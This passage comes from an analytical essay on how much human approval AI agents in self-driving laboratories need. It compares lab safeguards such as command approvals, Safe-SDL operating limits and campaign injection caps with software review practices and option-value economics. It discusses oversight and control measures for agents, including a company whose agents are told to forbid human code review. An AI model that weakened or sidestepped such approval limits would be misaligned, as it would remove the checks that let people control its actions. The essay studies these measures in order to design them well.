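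The best amount of permanganate is less certain. As it rose from half to four times the amount of starting material, the agent's figures were 30%, 78%, 27% and 100%. The chemistry might behave this way, but one badly prepared well could produce the same pattern, and the plate had only one well for each condition. Someone would need to repeat the reactions before relying on the result.

### Replaying the campaign with fewer measurements

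Because the campaign measured every well, Liu and colleagues could later test how good the agent's choices were when it couldn't measure them all. They replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored data for whichever well the agent selected. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with different injection limits.

| Injection limit | Campaigns | Campaigns that identified the best well | Chance that random choices include it |
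|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 6 | 0 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 to 28 | 8 | 8 | 57% to 100% |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. But a random order is a weak baseline. A simple rule of measuring one well for each oxidant, then the other three wells for the best-performing oxidant, would have found the best well on this plate in nine injections, whichever strength it started with. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent with such rules.

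The injection limit also seemed to affect how the agent searched. When it could measure all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one only at its 21st injection. This was a single simulated campaign, so the result may not be typical. If it is, a researcher who sets a generous limit to avoid a second approval could get a slower search.

The researchers didn't repeat the campaign with approval for each injection or batch, and they didn't measure any harm that the limits prevented. The results show that an agent can do useful work under a single approval, but not whether that is safer or more efficient than asking for approval more often.

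### Approval for particular commands

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory software that can ask a person for approval depending on what a command does. The software can ask before the agent moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or uses up a sample.

The system also limits what the agent can do after approval. Each instrument has a driver, a small program that turns a command such as "dispense this volume" into physical action. Engineers review the driver beforehand, and the agent can't rewrite it during an experiment. Before a command reaches the instrument, the software checks that the command exists, has the required inputs and uses values within the allowed range.

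Requiring approval for particular commands makes sense when each use is dangerous, as with the welding permits that chemical plants require. But Ren and colleagues' list is broad enough to include harmless work. In one of their examples, an agent dispenses a liquid, weighs it and adjusts the next volume until the amount is right. If the agent needed approval every time it used some of the liquid, a person would have to answer many nearly identical requests. The same rule would have required 20 approvals in the oxidant screen, for 4 microlitres of sample.

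The list can also be too coarse, because heating a reactor to 40°C and to 140°C are the same kind of command. The driver's temperature range can stop the agent from setting the temperature too high, but someone has to choose a range that suits the chemicals. Ren and colleagues say their system doesn't certify that the chemistry is safe. They report using it in several laboratories but don't report testing whether it prevents accidents.

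### Operating limits that include the chemistry

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for making self-driving laboratories safer, would extend the limits to physical and chemical hazards. It borrows the idea of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where the term means the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself.

Let x describe a laboratory's current state, including temperatures, pressures, stocks of material and robot positions. Each limit is a function cᵢ(x), and the state is acceptable only if cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every limit. If a reactor must stay at or below 150°C, the function is the temperature minus 150. It equals −10 at 140°C, which is acceptable, and 10 at 160°C, which isn't. Other limits can specify which chemicals may mix, where a robot arm may go and which steps must come first.

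Before the laboratory carries out an action, software reserves the equipment, simulates the action and checks that the whole predicted course stays within the limits. In one example, an AI system proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a rise to 300°C, so the software rejects the proposal, and the AI system then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The checks in the oxidant screen could not have caught this kind of danger. But the method depends on an accurate simulation, which is hardest to build for new reactions, where a laboratory may need it most.

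*Safe-SDL* would also give AI systems more freedom as they build up a safe record. An agent might need approval for every step at first, then be allowed to work within set limits after hundreds of operations without an incident. That is a reasonable standard for minor mistakes but a weak one for serious accidents, which may be too rare to show up in a few hundred operations.

There is little evidence yet on how well the proposal works in practice. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, lists safety statistics from real equipment as still pending.

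### Whether newer AI models recognise hazards better

*Safe-SDL* argues that laboratories need these limits because AI models' knowledge of laboratory safety is too limited. Its evidence comes from *LabSafety Bench*, in which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models from around the time of GPT-4o. The best model answered about 87% of the text-based multiple-choice questions correctly, but none scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in a situation. Newer or larger models weren't consistently better.

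Later models have improved somewhat. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) showed models pictures from a robot's cameras and asked them to spot hazards and plan safe actions.

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% |
| People | 92.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4o on the open-ended questions, which are closer to what an agent must do in a laboratory, but still far worse than people. On moderate- and high-risk tasks, it judged the danger correctly 67% of the time, no better than GPT-4o's 70%.

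Models compare better with people on general laboratory judgement. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both with questions, based on real laboratory photographs and records, about what was happening in an experiment and what to do next. On a set of 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%, compared with 45.9% for five PhD-level participants and 31.0% for five undergraduates. The low human scores suggest that the questions were hard or the marking strict, so a score of 44% doesn't mean that a model would usually make the wrong decision in ordinary work. The full test had only 21 questions on experimental safety, too few for a firm conclusion about hazards.

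Newer models are therefore better, but the results don't support relying on them alone to recognise danger. The evidence is also a little old, since neither of the 2026 tests included Claude Opus 5, the model used in the replayed oxidant campaigns. Even a model with excellent safety knowledge could act on a mislabelled sample or a faulty sensor reading, so limits that don't depend on its judgement would still be useful.

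### Which parts resemble software delivery

Most of these laboratory safeguards have a close counterpart in software delivery.

| Laboratory safeguard | Software counterpart | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on each request | Automated tests | Software tests usually run the new code, but these checks don't try out the experiment |
| Approved campaign limits | Standard change approved in advance | The campaign ends when it reaches its injection limit, while a standard change can continue indefinitely |
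| Reviewed instrument drivers | Peer-reviewed code | A correct driver can still carry out a dangerous experiment |
| Instrument reservations and queue | Release calendar | Experiments can also compete for the same sample |
| Log of requests and results | Version control | The log can't restore used material |

Standard changes are the most useful comparison for deciding how much one approval should cover. Approving a standard change or a whole campaign works only if the limits cover the hazards that matter. The oxidant campaign could use simple limits because people had already made the plate, but work that includes preparing reactions would also need limits on the chemistry, perhaps based on regulators' hazard categories.

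The comparison with version control is weaker. A laboratory log lets researchers trace what happened and, as in the replays, test different decisions on stored data, but it can't bring back a sample the agent has used up.

The word "rollback" can make this difference easy to miss. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a heater's rollback is to return to a safe temperature. That protects the equipment but doesn't undo a reaction the heat has already caused. They propose marking irreversible operations so that the software can require a higher level of approval or forbid automatic retries.

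The consequences of a command depend on how much material is left, so a fixed label on each type of command wouldn't be enough. A 0.2-microlitre injection matters little when the well is full, but if it uses the last of the sample, the measurement can't be repeated. Setting a minimum remaining amount would let the agent use most of the sample freely and require a new decision before it used the rest.

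## Where the software finding holds for experiments and where it fails

Peer review works for software partly because reviewers don't have to catch everything. DORA recommends combining it with automated tests and monitoring, which find many of the faults that a colleague misses. This approach depends on five conditions, which software teams can often take for granted:

- Failures show quickly.
- The team can restore the earlier state.
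- The work splits into small, independent pieces.
- A peer understands the change.
- Automated tests predict failure.

An experiment may meet all five conditions or almost none, so the software finding is a good guide to only some laboratory work.

### The five conditions in a laboratory

Some laboratory failures show up as quickly as a broken web page. In Liu and colleagues' oxidant screen, a missing reference signal revealed two failed transfers once the agent analysed those wells. Other failures can look like success. The oxidants containing hypochlorite used up nearly all the starting material but produced far less dye than permanganate did. A laboratory that measured only how much starting material was used up would have chosen poor conditions without noticing anything wrong.

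Mistaken conclusions can take even longer to surface. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that a successful run in a self-driving laboratory shows that the system met its targets under certain criteria, not that the result is new, applies more generally or is ready for use. If the laboratory overstates the result, the mistake may go unnoticed until another group tries to build on it.

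Software's greatest advantage is that teams can restore the earlier state. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* reports that elite performers recovered from failures 2,604 times faster than low performers. That figure is too high because the calculation counts a month as 5,040 hours, which is about seven months. With the 730 hours per month that the researchers used for lead time, the ratio would be about 450. Even so, software teams can clearly do a lot to limit harm after a failure. A laboratory can also restore its files, settings and methods, but not the material it has used.

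Experiments are also less independent than they look. The wells on a plate often share stock solutions, a dispensing robot and a measurement method, so one wrong stock concentration can ruin all of them. The wells depend on one another statistically too, because scientists learn by comparing them.

A colleague in the same research group can usually judge a routine measurement, but may struggle with an AI proposal that draws on several fields. The condition that a peer understands the work is weakening in software too. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests a few very active developers accounted for it. Among "fleet operators",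 presumably developers who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Some software companies have dropped this condition. Newman and colleagues quote one company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. A team that works this way has to rely on automated checks, and few laboratories could do the same. Engineers can run new code on a test system without affecting customers, but chemists can't try out a reaction without carrying it out. They can simulate it or run it on a smaller scale, but either may miss a danger. Liu and colleagues suggest adding an AI agent that specialises in chemical safety to assess the hazards before a researcher approves a campaign's limits.

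Software tests have a similar weakness. DORA notes that serious incidents often come from interactions between parts that each seem to work normally, and that a test system may never reproduce them.

Fixed limits work well as automated checks on both software changes and experiments. DORA describes thresholds that block a change even after a colleague has approved it, for example if it would raise storage costs too much. A laboratory's limit on reactor temperature works the same way, and applying it doesn't require predicting what the experiment will do.

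An inexpensive screen of common, harmless materials can therefore nearly meet all five conditions. An experiment that uses the last of a patient's blood sample fails the second condition and may fail others.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Approval unit | Approver | Can people restore the earlier state? | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of DevOps surveys | A release or significant change | Board, senior manager or teammate | Usually | Delivery speed and employees' estimates of failures |
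| British financial firms | A major change | Board | Usually | Incidents in firms' records |
| He and colleagues' company | A pull request | Teammate, software or both | Usually | Output, review activity and reverts |
| Knight Capital | None, as no rule required a second person's check | Nobody | No, for completed trades | Financial loss |
| TSB | One migration of most customers | Directors | No | Disruption and fines |
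| CrowdStrike | A procedure covering many updates | Automated checks | Yes, but often by hand | Crashed computers |
| Flixborough | None, as nobody did a design review | Managers, informally | No | Deaths |
| Biosafety committees | A project, or one experiment if the risk is high | Committee, sometimes with NIH | Not after an infection or release | Very little on safety |
| Oxidant screen | A campaign | Researcher | No, but it used very little material | Usable data and the best oxidant |

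The data on large numbers of changes come from work that teams can usually reverse. Most of the evidence on permanent harm comes from single disasters, which have no comparison group. The oxidant screen is the closest case to an AI-run laboratory, but it provides no data on whether approval prevented harm. Nobody in these cases varied the approval unit while keeping the approver and the checks the same, so the table can't show which unit is safest.

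### Losses that nobody can reverse

Sunstein (2010) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only moves forward. Customers can't get back the hour they lost to an outage. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Separating repairable damage from permanent damage helps in deciding how much review an experiment needs.

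| Loss | What people can still do | What they can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Used-up sample | Collect another, if the source still exists | A sample from a particular moment, such as before a patient's treatment |
| Damaged equipment | Repair or replace it | The lost instrument time |
| Injury or animal suffering | Treat the injury or stop the study | A life, lasting health or the suffering that has already happened |
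| Release of an organism or chemical | Contain it and clean up | The harm already done, and control over anything that has spread |
| Dangerous knowledge | Restrict access to the records | Secrecy, once other people know the method |

Damaged equipment is the least troubling of these, because labs can buy replacements for most instruments. Releasing a living organism can do much more harm than the amount released would suggest, because the organism can multiply.

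Dangerous knowledge is an unusual risk because it can come from an experiment that works perfectly. If scientists discover how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the laboratory has no failed run to report, and its failure rate may even fall. Limits on volume or on the number of experiments do little to prevent this, because one small experiment may reveal the method. Before an experiment starts, a reviewer has to consider what the scientists would learn from it.

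Restore time can't measure permanent losses, because there is no working state to return to. A laboratory's average restore time would therefore leave out its worst losses. The laboratory could report an average of 20 minutes for a year in which it restarted a robot 50 times and also destroyed an irreplaceable sample.

Software teams can also make up for frequent failures by recovering faster. Ten six-minute outages add up to the same downtime as one hour-long outage. A laboratory can't make up for more injuries by responding to each one faster, although a fast response may make an injury less severe. It has to prevent injuries or limit their severity beforehand.

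### The value of keeping options open

In the 1970s, economists studied the decision to build on natural land that nobody could later restore. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that keeping the land untouched can have a value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out. Henry's example was a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

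The same reasoning applies to a scarce sample. Suppose a laboratory has just enough of a patient's blood for one test. A standard test today would produce information worth $10,000. A new method has a 40% chance of producing information worth $22,000 and would otherwise produce nothing. Within a month, trials on ordinary blood will show whether the new method works. By then the standard test would be worth $9,000 because its results would arrive later.

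If the laboratory waits for the trials, it can choose the better test in either case. The expected value of waiting is

0.4 × $22,000 + 0.6 × $9,000 = $14,200.

If the laboratory waited but learned nothing, it would choose the standard test, worth $9,000, over a 40% chance of $22,000, worth $8,800 on average. The information from the trials is therefore worth $14,200 − $9,000, or $5,200, provided that the laboratory still has the blood.

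Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form of this comparison. Let A and B be the uncertain values of two possible uses, and let E mean the expected value. The value of learning before choosing is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

This is never negative, because someone who knows the outcomes can always make the choice they would have made without knowing them, and can sometimes do better.

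In the blood example, the delay also makes the standard test worth $1,000 less, which reduces the net gain from waiting to $4,200. OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the term "quasi-option value" for this net gain. If no trials were under way, the laboratory should run the standard test today, because it would lose $1,000 by waiting and learn nothing. Irreversibility is a reason to delay only if the laboratory also expects to learn something that could change its decision.

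Delay can cause permanent losses too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science may avoid unnecessary spending but allows more warming. In research, stored blood can deteriorate, an outbreak can end before anyone has studied it, and patients can die while a useful treatment goes untested. Experiments that are never run don't produce accident reports, so these losses are easy to overlook.

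The value of waiting is also easy to exaggerate. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. A laboratory might similarly gain more from carefully estimating what a sample is worth than from elaborately analyzing when to use it.

A bigger difficulty in applying this argument to research is that the early models assume information arrives over time whatever the decision-maker does, while in a laboratory it often arrives only because someone runs an experiment. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for waiting can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. If trials on ordinary blood couldn't show whether the new method works on this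 patient's blood, a month's delay would achieve nothing. Where there is enough material, it may be best to use a small part of it to learn how to use the rest.

### When a review pays for itself

A simple calculation shows when a review is worth its cost. Let q be the chance that a proposed experiment is bad, d the chance that a reviewer catches the problem, and L the loss from a bad experiment, including both what people can't recover and what they spend on repairs. If c is the cost of the review, it pays when

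q × d × L > c.

Suppose 2% of proposed experiments are bad, a reviewer catches 30% of the bad ones, and each review costs $40 of a scientist's time. These numbers are hypothetical.

| Loss from a bad experiment | Expected saving from review | Cost of review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $3 | $40 | Skip the review |
| About $6,700 | $40 | $40 | Either |
| $50,000 | $300 | $40 | Review |

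The break-even loss is c/(qd), or $40 divided by 0.006. It is proportional to the cost of review, so a laboratory that halved that cost to $20 could justify reviewing experiments with a potential loss of about $3,300.

The calculation leaves out the cost of sound experiments that reviewers wrongly stop. If reviewers stop 1% of sound experiments, and each mistake costs $300 in delay and extra work, the average cost is about $2.94 per proposal. That cancels nearly all of the $3 benefit in the first row, before counting the reviewer's time. But people who expect a review may prepare more carefully, which would reduce q.

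The same figures can show whether one approval should cover a whole plate. Suppose each of 96 wells costs $500 to replace and has an independent 2% chance of being bad. Reviewing every well separately at $40 each would cost $3,840 and, with a 30% catch rate, save $288 on average. A single $40 review of the whole plate would save the same $288 if it still caught 30% of the bad wells, but only $29 if the reviewer skimmed the plan and caught 3%. The plate review breaks even at a catch rate of about 4%, so it is worth doing unless covering the whole plate at once makes the reviewer far less attentive.

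Reviewers may pay less attention to each request when they have more to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by nearly half as the load per reviewer doubled. If the catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 30% to 16%, one review of the plate would still save about $155. But the share with comments is only a rough substitute for a catch rate, and a plate has 96 times as many wells as a single-well request. Nobody seems to have measured how the catch rate changes as scientists approve larger sets of experiments.

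A single shared error, such as a stock solution prepared at the wrong strength, could also ruin all 96 wells. With a 2% chance of such an error, the expected loss is 2% of $48,000, or $960 per plate. Independent errors have the same expected loss, but they would spoil about two wells on a typical plate, while the shared error would ruin one whole plate in 50 and leave the rest untouched.

A reviewer may catch the shared error more easily in one review of the plate, because they can check a short list of stock solutions instead of 96 wells. At a catch rate of 30%, the review would again save $288. A scientist who approved the wells one by one might never see the list, and every well would look consistent with its neighbours.

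Running one well first could work even better. If that trial revealed 90% of shared errors, it would save about $855 on average by protecting the other 95 wells. The main drawback would be the delay, because a successful trial well can often count towards the experiment. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error", and an early trial is a good defence against a mistake that the equipment would otherwise repeat thousands of times.

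The formula is less useful for injuries and releases. People disagree about how to express a death in dollars, and the probabilities can be too small to measure. Suppose a release would cause $1 billion of harm. At a 30% catch rate, a $40 review would be worth its cost if the chance of a release were greater than about 1 in 7.5 million. No laboratory could tell from its records whether its risk was above that figure. It makes more sense to require review for whole categories of dangerous work, as the biosafety rules do, than to calculate the benefit for each experiment.

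### Why one well is often too small a unit

A teammate can usually reject one pull request without holding up the others, but a scientist who rejects one well in an experiment may make the remaining wells less informative, because their value comes from comparing them.

The simplest case is a control, a well that omits the treatment or another ingredient to provide a baseline. Liu and colleagues included four among their 28 wells. A reviewer who judged each well by its likely dye yield might have rejected the controls first, but the agent used them as part of its evidence that it had identified the dye correctly.

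Replicates are repeated wells with the same conditions, and they show how much results vary by chance. If s is the typical random variation between identical wells, the uncertainty in a comparison between two treatments with n wells each is

s × √(2/n).

A reviewer who cuts the replicates from four to two to save material increases the comparison's standard error by about 41%. With only one well per treatment, as in the oxidant screen, scientists can't use that experiment to estimate the variation.

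Scientists also assign treatments to wells at random, so that differences between parts of the plate tend to even out. Suppose a strong and a weak dose of a drug each have eight wells, four at the edge of the plate and four in the middle. Liquid evaporates faster at the edge, which raises every reading there by 10 units. Both averages rise by 5 units, so the difference between the doses is still correct.

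Now suppose a reviewer rejects the four edge wells with the strong dose because those wells spill more easily. The average for the strong dose is now accurate, but the average for the weak dose is still 5 units too high. The vetoes have therefore biased the measured difference between the doses by 5 units, even though each veto had a sensible reason and every remaining well worked properly.

The statistical design determines the smallest set of experiments that can answer the question, and the approval unit should be no smaller than that set. Comparing six oxidants could take most of a plate, while checking whether an instrument works may take only one injection. A reviewer who objects to part of a design should usually remove a whole treatment or ask for a new design. Nobody should run a dangerous well just to protect the statistics, but after it is removed, someone should check whether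 the remaining wells can still answer the question.

A campaign that chooses experiments as it goes can cope better with a veto, because the AI system can select another. But some experiments are hard to replace. King describes how the robot scientist Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast. If a reviewer had blocked the only experiment that separated two hypotheses, further work might not have shown which was right. The record also needs to show that a person blocked the experiment, so that the AI system doesn't treat the missing result as a failed experiment.

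Repeated approvals can create another bias if the approver sees the results so far. Suppose two treatments have the same effect, and a scientist compares them after each of five equal batches, stopping as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The chance of reporting a false difference is then about 14% instead of 5%. The scientist can avoid this by choosing the number of batches in advance or by using a stopping rule that allows for repeated tests. The approver can still halt the work for safety reasons.

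### How far irreversibility supports outside review

Much laboratory work is cheap to repeat, which is a strong reason to apply the software finding to it fairly directly. When replacing a failed well costs a few dollars, having a person review each well will usually cost more than it saves. Small trials, quick measurements and automatic limits are likely to prevent more waste than that review would.

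A cheap experiment can still be dangerous. A few dollars' worth of chemicals can start a fire, and a cheap culture can infect someone. The cost of materials alone therefore shouldn't decide the level of review. L has to cover all the harm a bad experiment could do, including harm to people outside the laboratory.

When work is dangerous or irreplaceable, there is good reason for someone to review the plan beforehand, because mistakes can't be undone. But a distant board won't necessarily review it well. High stakes don't give board members a better understanding of the work, as TSB's migration showed.

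The formula also applies to a board that reviews a plan after a knowledgeable colleague has. Suppose the colleague catches 30% of bad experiments, as before. The board costs $600 per proposal and catches 10% of the bad experiments that remain. It then prevents 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.14%, of proposals from going wrong, so it pays for itself only if the loss from a bad experiment is more than about $430,000. If the board includes a specialist who catches half of the remaining problems, the break-even loss falls to about $86,000.

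An outside reviewer is therefore most useful when they know something the team doesn't, or when they have no stake in the experiment going ahead. The veterinarian who checks a change of painkiller in an animal study has both advantages, whereas a group of managers who depend on the team for all their information has neither. The veterinarian also doesn't need a committee meeting to check the change.
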